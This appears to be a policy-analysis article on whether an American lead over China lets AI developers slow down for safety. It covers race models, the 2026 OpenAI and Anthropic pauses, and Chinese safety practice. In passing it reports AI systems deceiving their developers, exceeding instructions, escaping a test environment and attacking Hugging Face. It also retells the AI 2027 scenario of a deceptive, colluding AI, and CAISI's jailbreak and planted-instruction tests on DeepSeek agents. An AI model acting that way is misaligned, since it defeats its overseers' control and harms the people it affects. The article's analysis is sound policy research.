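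The formula also differs from Amodei's rule that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead. In the first example, the leader gives up 0.6 for safety with a lead of only 0.3. It can do this because the follower also wants to avoid a disaster and would take some precautions of its own. The leader gives up exactly its lead only at *e* = 1, so Amodei's rule fits a rival that would take any risk to avoid losing.

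These figures give the lead as a multiple of the delay that complete safety would cause, not in months. If that delay were a year, a six-month lead would be 0.5, which is enough for complete safety at an enmity of 0.5 but leaves a 50 per cent risk at an enmity of 1. If the delay were five years, the same lead would achieve very little.

### When the nearest rival is also American

With more than two teams, only the gap between the first and the second matters. If both are American, controls on China don't widen it.

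Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation also works if enmity differs. The leader then has to stay at or below Δ/*e* for each rival, and the lowest of these limits decides how safe it can be. Suppose an American company is 0.1 ahead of another American company, with enmity of 0.2, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese one, with enmity of 0.5. The effects of different policies, again with invented numbers, would be:

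| Policy | Safety limit from American rival | Safety limit from Chinese rival | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither controls nor regulation | 0.5 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Controls raise the lead over China to 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% |
| The same controls also double China's enmity | 0.5 | 0.45 | 55% |
| A law binds American companies, without controls | None | 0.6 | 40% |
| A law and controls, with enmity unchanged | None | 0.9 | 10% |

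In this example the controls help only if a law also stops American companies from undercutting each other, which is the combination Amodei asks for. If the Chinese company were the closest rival, the controls would help even without the law.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines domestic rivalry in more detail, modeling companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes into speed and the risk rises. Once the number of companies passes a critical point, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. She also said that restricting resources does not always help,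 because when there are few competitors, extra resources can let each devote more to safety. If so, a developer with fewer chips is not necessarily less dangerous.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months when they compete and 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. The rule reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions from an AI Futures Project scenario, so only the direction and rough size of the change are results. A company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals only partly follow.

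Contrary to the other results on the number of competitors, Polborn (2025) finds in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that recklessness is worst with exactly two competitors and falls as more join, though a single developer would be safer still. With many competitors, a small cut in precautions is less likely to decide who wins. In this model, the most reckless competitor determines the risk for everyone, and the others match its level because extra caution would make them lose the race without preventing the disaster. A careful leader therefore could not make the world safe by taking more precautions. Containment would help only if it pushed the reckless competitor out of the race.

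### What each side knows

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race can become more dangerous when teams know more. In one example, enmity is 1 and capabilities vary randomly between 0 and 3. By their formulas, two teams run no risk of disaster if neither knows even its own capability, a 15 per cent risk if each knows only its own, and a 30 per cent risk if each knows both. With five teams, the risks in the same three cases are 40, 50 and 54 per cent.

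A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, so a team that cut corners wins only when every team is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often than every team being weak.

This result depends on the better score always winning. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck, so a higher score improves a country's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small advantage matters. As luck disappears, their model gives the same Δ/*e* formula. With more luck, a country gains less by sacrificing safety. Public information then becomes safer than private information, because a country that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble.

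Their best example of the opposite case is the missile race of the late 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. This false belief led the United States to start a crash programme even though it was ahead. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

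For containment, this suggests that a wide lead is safer if the follower knows about it. China's total compute is uncertain by more than a factor of two, and companies keep some models private, so both governments could easily misjudge the gap. Publishing better measurements might make the race less intense if the gap is large, but more intense if it turns out to be small.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the eventual loser's work is dangerous too. Each country then gets less protection from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. If both countries contribute equally to the risk, precautions can fall by half when neither knows its own capability and enmity is at its maximum. A lead is worth less when the loser's work is dangerous, because China could cause a catastrophe from second place.

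### A follower that gambles

In the basic model, widening the lead never reduces safety if enmity stays the same. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds an exception. In its model, two countries gradually learn about a risky technology, and in each period they choose whether to use it now or wait until they understand it better. The most powerful version a country can build is also the one it understands least.

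A follower waits if it has little chance of success or could live with losing. But if losing would be terrible and its cruder technology has a decent chance of working, the follower uses it at once. Facing such a follower, the leader may also move early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. If the follower caught up, it could get the same performance more safely, so the risk to both countries would fall. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the finish of a race, where those who are level have too much to lose by cheating, those far behind give up, and those in between may take a short cut.

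This makes partial containment look risky. A China that is three to nine months behind is a capable follower. If enmity is high, controls that slow it without making its position hopeless could give it the strongest incentive to gamble. A much larger lead might avoid that problem, but so might a smaller one. Stafford and colleagues warn against using the model as a general reason to widen or narrow gaps. They suggest reducing enmity instead, which never raises the risk in their model.

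They also find that safety research can increase the total risk of disaster. In one example with fairly low enmity, the countries hold back from using the most powerful version when its disaster risk is just over 20 per cent. If research lowers that risk to just under 17 per cent, both use it, and the total risk goes up. Further improvements bring it down again. So safety work that uses up a lead may do little good, or some harm, if it makes an unsafe system look just safe enough to use.

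Roussel and colleagues reach a more mixed result. Each country either pauses, which is safe, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The cost of catastrophe is *C*, measured against the benefit of a safe win, and losing the race safely is worth nothing. Their formulas give these outcomes when technical uncertainty is low and the leader, if there is one, would have an 88 per cent chance of winning with both countries racing or both pausing:

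| Cost of catastrophe | Countries level | One country well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| *C* = 1 | Both race | Both race |
| *C* = 2.5 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| *C* = 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |

When the countries are evenly matched and *C* is 2.5 or 5, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. If one country has a lead and *C* is 2.5, the leader can pause whatever the follower does, but the follower sees its best chance to win and races. It then wins about 38 per cent of the time, which makes the total risk of catastrophe about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when equals race and zero when both pause. If *C* is 5, the follower fears a catastrophe too much to race, so a lead guarantees a joint pause, which equals would have to negotiate. Under these assumptions, a lead is most useful when the country behind takes the danger very seriously.

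*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible when the most capable AI gets ahead of that research. Both companies race if the danger is small, but they can pace themselves without a treaty if it is large. Whichever company is behind still races, while the leader goes a certain distance beyond what is known to be safe, then stops until either safety research or its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a self-interested leader might let its lead disappear while it waited, which Amodei's plan does not allow.

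A little experimental evidence suggests that people who are behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves paid more but increased the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The results did not support their preregistered hypotheses about the level of risk and people's attitudes to it. When they looked for other patterns in the 338 participants' choices, they found that people made more unsafe moves when they were behind or when their opponent had just made one, and the second effect was much stronger. The effect of being behind was statistically significant in only one of the two main analyses, and the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment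 is weak evidence about governments facing a shared catastrophe.

### How long a leader can stop

Of these models, the one in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives containment the strongest support. In it, a follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it as the gap closes, so the follower slows down too. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, so a six-month lead would allow a year's pause.

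Both of those numbers are assumptions from the AI Futures Project. They are consistent in Gan's model only if the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader, which nobody has measured. If the follower in Gan's model had as much compute as the leader and was still six months behind, it would catch up in only 4.4 months. The compute gap therefore adds about seven and a half months to the possible pause for the same six-month lead. This is a good reason to care about chips even if Chinese models remain close to American ones, as long as the United States actually pauses.

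The timing of the slowdown also matters. Gan tested a monthly limit on risk and a rule requiring companies to do research with older models. Both made the leader's AI safer but raised the risk for the world when the follower kept racing. They slowed the leader mostly near the end, when the follower could catch up using very capable and less safe systems. A plan to save the whole lead for the most dangerous stage could have the same problem.

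### The two endings of *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario with two endings. In it, an American company called OpenBrain is about two months ahead of DeepCent, a Chinese rival that relies on a stolen American model. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest AI is working against them, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it.

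In the first ending, the committee fears that China will overtake and carries on after superficial fixes. The AI's successor pretends to serve its owners, arranges a false peace with its Chinese counterpart and eventually kills nearly everyone. In the second, the committee shuts the AI down and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain can risk slowing down because the government has pooled the computing power of other American companies under it. Humans keep control of the American AI, but only a very small group of them.

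The second ending follows the logic of the domestic-rival example, because removing American competition makes the lead over China usable. But both endings begin with the same lead and the same rivalry, and they reach opposite results because the same committee makes different decisions. In the basic model, a given lead and a given enmity produce only one safety level.

### The assumptions that matter most

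All these models of rivalry between countries treat hostility as fixed or let the modeler vary it. None has hostility rise because the leader tried to hold the follower back, which is the critics' main claim about containment. The models show how much extra hostility would cancel out a longer lead, but not how much hostility the chip controls have caused. Nobody has measured *e* for Beijing, and a government's own leaders might disagree about its value.

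The results also depend on whose mistakes can cause a catastrophe. Keeping a careful country in front is very valuable if only the winner's mistakes can cause one. If any developer's mistakes can, the follower's precautions matter as much as the leader's, and a lead is useful mainly if it discourages the follower from continuing.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each team knows how dangerous its AI is. A developer that thinks its system is 95 per cent safe when the true figure is 60 per cent will stop taking precautions too early, however long its lead. Their model also leaves out enmity above 1, where a government would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. With enmity that high, a leader could safely spend only part of its lead.

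Finally, the leader in the basic model can use its lead only for safety. It gets the same payoff for winning narrowly as for winning by a wide margin, so it gives up as much speed as it can while still winning. A real company could instead use its lead to release products, attract customers and investors, or get even further ahead.

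## What American companies and officials have done with the lead

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some of their training and gave safety as the reason. These decisions are the best evidence so far on whether American developers will give up part of a lead for safety. They have given up days or weeks, mostly after something went wrong. Officials in Washington have done less and often cite China as a reason to regulate lightly.

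### Why Amodei thinks extra time is useful now

People have called for a pause in AI development since at least 2023. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense then because nobody could say what developers would do with the time. The models of 2023 could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little about alignment from studying them. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, which gives researchers real misbehaviour to study.

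Amodei changed his mind partly because of an incident in July 2026, when a safety test of OpenAI's models turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he wants all frontier companies to act as if the incident had happened to them.

His September plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so they could check whether the company was keeping its safety promises. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

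Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time without them losing commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. No American company would fall behind another if they all slowed down equally, but the United States would keep its lead only if China slowed down too or the United States sped up again in time. American companies would also need the government's help to coordinate, because competition law limits what rivals can agree among themselves.

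In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous models. Under the law, a company that trained a much more capable model would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

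### What the companies have slowed down

OpenAI acted first, stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest model intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, the company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, Liu Xiaojie (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

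On 25 September OpenAI announced another pause in frontier model training after an agent got out of its test environment. According to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the company said it would abandon that training run and start a new one with more alignment measures. Three days later it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, a month after the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

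Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work after incidents in its own safety tests, according to Beijing Business Today. In his November essay, Amodei announced several further steps:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data.
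- It moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve its models to safety projects, as Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for capabilities research.
- It paused launches of new frontier models.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. He also said that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay is a small counterexample to Mowshowitz's conclusion in October, based on the company's share prospectus, that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

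### How much of the lead this spends

How much of the lead a six-week wait would use up depends on how much later dangerous AI would arrive, which the AI Futures Project has estimated with its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median delays below. For the two waiting periods, the figures run from the delay in fully automating AI research to the longer delay in automating nearly all white-collar work. The last two columns divide each delay by a lead of three months, as some people estimate it, or nine months, assuming that China does not slow down.

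| Measure | Estimated delay | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | 2 to 3% | About 1% |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | 2 to 4 weeks | 15 to 31% | 5 to 10% |
| 60- to 90-day wait, kept up throughout | 2 to 5 months | 67 to 167% | 22 to 56% |

The training delay has so little effect because Anthropic's staff can still improve algorithms and data, and work on the AI models they already have. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but even a delay several times as long would be only a week or two.

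The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up, which it has not promised to do. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same AI Futures model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both that and the 126 days from a 60-day wait are far shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei hopes for. While a company waits, it can do its research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

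Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström, who wants to stop the car, first read Amodei as proposing to slow to about 50, but now thinks 85 is closer.

The delay can be useful even if it postpones dangerous AI by only two to three days. It gives Anthropic time to protect its weights before it trains a model that spies would especially want to steal, and stolen weights could wipe out much of the lead at once. More than 100 people could also work on safety in the meantime. If these figures are right, a developer can do more safety work before a given model without giving up much of its lead. But this adds little time before dangerous AI arrives, and Lifland thinks developers need many years.

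Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a pause is a sacrifice or ordinary scheduling. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for later stages of training. Liu reported that some people had similar doubts about OpenAI and suggested that a safety pause could become a convenient excuse for a disappointing training run. Embedded evaluators could check such claims. Anthropic has begun working with some, and in November OpenAI announced its first group, from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

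### Did the lead make the slowdowns possible?

If a comfortable lead makes developers careful, they should slow down most when China is furthest behind. The timing in 2026 does not fit this prediction well. Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July, and OpenAI paused training the next month. Neither company had announced anything comparable when the lead was wider, though models were also less dangerous then.

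Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, suggests that American companies felt able to slow down because their new defences against distillation had set Chinese companies back. That could help explain Anthropic's decision to slow down, but Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro five weeks before Amodei announced the slowdown. OpenAI said it slowed down because its models were becoming dangerous faster than its safeguards were improving. OpenAI, at least, therefore seems to have acted more out of alarm than because it had time to spare. The lead may still have helped, since executives might have ignored the same concerns if a Chinese company had been ahead.

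### The record on the other side

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited that decision and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories also accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They included Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who want AI to advance faster. Their agreement suggests that the charge of inconsistency persuades people who disagree about the danger.

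The November delay partly answers this criticism, because Anthropic did hold back a training run on its own. But a company can cancel a voluntary delay whenever a rival gets too close, and Anthropic gave up the advance commitment that was meant to hold in that situation.

Amodei justifies staying at the front by what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. The leading company has the most influence of this kind, though he admits that its lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices, and that even its best practices are badly inadequate.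 Amodei also says a company can have some of this influence without leading, which weakens the case for taking the lead.

OpenAI was under growing commercial pressure when it paused in August. Liu reported that the company's revenue rose 18 per cent between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Investors were disappointed because Anthropic was growing much faster and took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter.

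Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told employees in September that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. The article adds that agreement might be difficult. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

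### China as an argument against regulation

American companies were warning about Chinese competition before there were any frontier chatbots to compare. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would cause the country to fall behind China. Transformer documents several later cases:

- **California's SB 1047.** This 2024 bill would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
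- **The American Edge Project.** In 2025 this advocacy group, funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.
- **OpenAI's advice on the federal AI plan.** The company mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.
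- **Leading the Future.** Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched this political fund, which raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda and oppose policies that it says would help China gain AI superiority.

Transformer's main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, so its reporters have a viewpoint too, but the advertisements and submissions are public. Their effect on the law is harder to show. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. California later passed an AI safety law, SB 53, despite the same warnings about China.

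The argument has had more success in Washington. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the decision by pointing to DeepSeek's new model. Sacks said the order had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would do the same to its own.

Trump's position shifted slightly in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force. Amodei says a White House accord on superintelligence recommended industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026) that Trump did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we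 oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", an attempt by a company to have rules written in its favour. This objection is separate from the one about China, and a longer lead would not answer it.

Trump's condition about China suggests he might accept stronger guardrails if the United States had a bigger lead. The history of lobbying is less encouraging for supporters of containment, because companies used the same argument about China in 2018, 2024 and 2026, whatever the size of the lead. Each time, it helped them oppose rules they disliked for other reasons.

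### What safety rules would cost

Scott Alexander estimated in a 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, that the AI safety laws then under discussion would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model. The laws would require large companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties and report the results.

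He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit groups that test models, at about $5 million and $15 million. He assumed that similar work would cost OpenAI $25 million, while training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. At the low end of that range, testing would add 0.1 per cent to the cost of training. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 per cent. He allowed another 1 per cent for future laws that might require outside audits and tracking of chips. The total of 2 per cent would reduce a tenfold compute lead over China to about 9.8-fold.

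At fourfold annual growth in compute, losing 2 per cent sets the leader back about five days. Alexander admits he could be wrong by a factor of ten. If each law caused a 10 per cent loss, one would set the leader back about three and a half weeks and two about seven weeks.

OpenAI has since estimated that monitoring its models during training and testing adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used for the monitored activity, though the amount varies widely between tasks. A company would lose about seven weeks of progress if this applied to all its compute. The actual loss would be smaller because pretraining needs no such monitoring, but the estimate still suggests that serious safeguards for AI agents would slow companies much more than the paperwork and tests in Alexander's estimate. Few other figures on safety spending are public. Anthropic says that it devotes a "substantial fraction"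 of its efforts to risks, but gives no number.

The stronger objection is that time matters more than money. Alexander's 1 per cent includes some delay, but the insiders who suggested it were thinking of laws that let companies keep training while they complied. A law that forces a company to wait would set it back much more. Lifland estimates that the wait Amodei proposes would delay a company by two to five months, which could erase a three-month lead. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra supports this, since the company probably lost much less by running the tests than by cancelling the model.

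The claim that safety rules would make America lose the race is a weak objection to laws on testing and disclosure but a reasonable one to long compulsory delays. Some rules could even protect the lead. Alexander points out that SB 53 makes companies disclose how they guard unreleased weights, which should help keep the weights from Chinese spies as well as rogue AI systems.

Alexander also considers looser export controls far more damaging to the American position than safety rules. Sacks tried to loosen those controls while opposing safety regulation because of the race with China. On the estimates given earlier, the full H200 sales that Washington permitted in January 2026 could shorten the lead by about 11 months, while safety rules would shorten it by about five days on Alexander's 2 per cent figure. Anyone who accepts an 11-month loss has little reason to oppose testing because it might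 shorten the lead by a week.

### Whether China or American rivals are the tighter constraint

In his second essay, Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, an American company that slows down alone will usually lose its place to another American company before a Chinese one catches up. By Raschka's measure, China is only about three months behind, so the two gaps are nearly equal.

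The companies' behaviour suggests that domestic rivalry matters more to them than competition from China. OpenAI's investors compared its growth with Anthropic's, and Altman wanted rival laboratories to join any pause. Customers can switch immediately between American companies, but some American businesses cannot use Chinese models. This evidence is not decisive, because Chinese competition still affects prices and executives may say less in public about their fears of China than they do in private.

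The main obstacle to a slowdown depends on how long it lasts. For the delays of weeks that companies have tried so far, it is the risk of losing ground to each other. If Congress required every American company to slow development by the year or two that Amodei has in mind, the main obstacle would be China, because the present American lead would run out before the slowdown ended. Extra months gained through export controls would then be useful. Lifland, who wants a slowdown of many years, thinks no lead the United States could realistically have would be enough without China's agreement.

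## How safely Chinese developers build while they are behind

Even if American developers used a lead to make their own systems safe, a Chinese developer could still cause a catastrophe while behind. The value of a lead therefore depends partly on how careful Chinese developers are. Outside testers have generally found Chinese models easier to misuse than the best American ones, and most Chinese companies publish little about their own safety tests. But China has binding rules on AI that the United States lacks, and several Chinese companies showed more caution during 2026.

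### What outside testers found

The most quoted test comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's training to refuse them. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also ran the models as agents and planted instructions meant to divert them from their tasks. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions. In the simulation, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

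CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported, so the results leave out any filters DeepSeek adds to its own service. They do show what anyone who downloads the model can get from it. CAISI is not a neutral party, since Trump's AI plan told it to evaluate Chinese models and the commerce secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But a difference between 94 and 8 per cent is too large to put down to a slanted choice of questions alone, and later tests point the same way:

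- **Kimi K2.5.** Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026, which found that this Moonshot model failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons far more often than American frontier models. Anthropic gives no figures for this.
- **DeepSeek V4-Pro.** *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, found that the model refused every direct harmful request but that its safeguards were brittle.
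- **GLM-5.2.** The non-profit group SaferAI judged this model, made by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), to be close to the frontier in ability and far behind in safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.
- **Kimi K3.** In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's next major model on hacking. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

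The Kimi K3 test is better evidence of ability than of relative caution, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. When tested on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best models did so for about 20. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone gave it a way in.

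These tests mostly measure whether a model will help someone with bad intentions. They provide little evidence of whether its developers could detect and correct it if it were working against them. Amodei's claim that Chinese builders would take less care is mainly about this second danger, on which there is much less evidence. Concordia AI, the Beijing safety consultancy, monitors frontier models for both dangers. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

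### What Chinese companies disclose

As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on CBRN risks, according to a count that Anthropic cites. This count measures disclosure, since a company can run tests without publishing the results. Some evidence suggests the testing is thin too. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, by a researcher who is nearly as worried about catastrophe from Chinese AI as from American AI, says that Chinese companies do not test for dangerous abilities before release.

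Chinese institutions do test the companies' models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and recruits companies through an industry alliance. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the latest round, which includes a test of how autonomously AI can write code. But CAICT has mostly published results without naming the models, so customers can't use the results to choose a safer model, and companies have little reason to fear a bad score.

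### China's rules and voluntary promises

Since 2023, any company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to register it with the government first. According to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, companies had registered 748 services by the end of 2025. Each application must contain a security self-assessment of more than 100 pages, including the origin of the training data and how the model handles forbidden content. The US government requires nothing similar of American developers.

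In its review of 2024, Concordia AI compared the registration process to a licensing regime, but one concerned with content, discrimination and other domestic matters. A model could pass by avoiding banned political topics and still help someone write malware. The rule also applies to services for the public, so it does not clearly cover a powerful model that a company uses only for its own research, where a loss of control might well begin.

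Beijing could add new risks to the existing process. A speaker in *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk published by FAR.AI, pointed out that regulators worried about biological weapons could ask developers to cover that risk in their self-assessments.

Official guidance already covers more than the binding rules do. In September 2025, China's main AI standards body, TC260, issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that it showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models. Version 3.0 followed a year later. The same month, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and the use of AI in biology.

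TC260 has also published a report on the safety of AI agents. It proposes eight new standards, mostly for near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of software, but also discusses limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene (Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

Not all Chinese officials and advisers treat these dangers as urgent. In late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI might escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. China also added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but Concordia AI noted that it created no new binding duties for developers.

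Chinese companies have promised more on safety than they have done. By January 2025, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had made voluntary safety commitments much like those of Western companies (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*), but DeepSeek was missing from the second round in July 2025. Some Chinese companies had also signed international commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. American companies have also gone back on promises, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

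### The growth of Chinese safety research

By Concordia AI's count, Chinese researchers were publishing nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety by 2024. They had moved beyond refining the standard method of training models on human feedback to studying how several AI systems behave together and whether models seek power. They did less work on interpreting what happens inside large models, which is one of the main ways researchers hope to detect deceptive ones.

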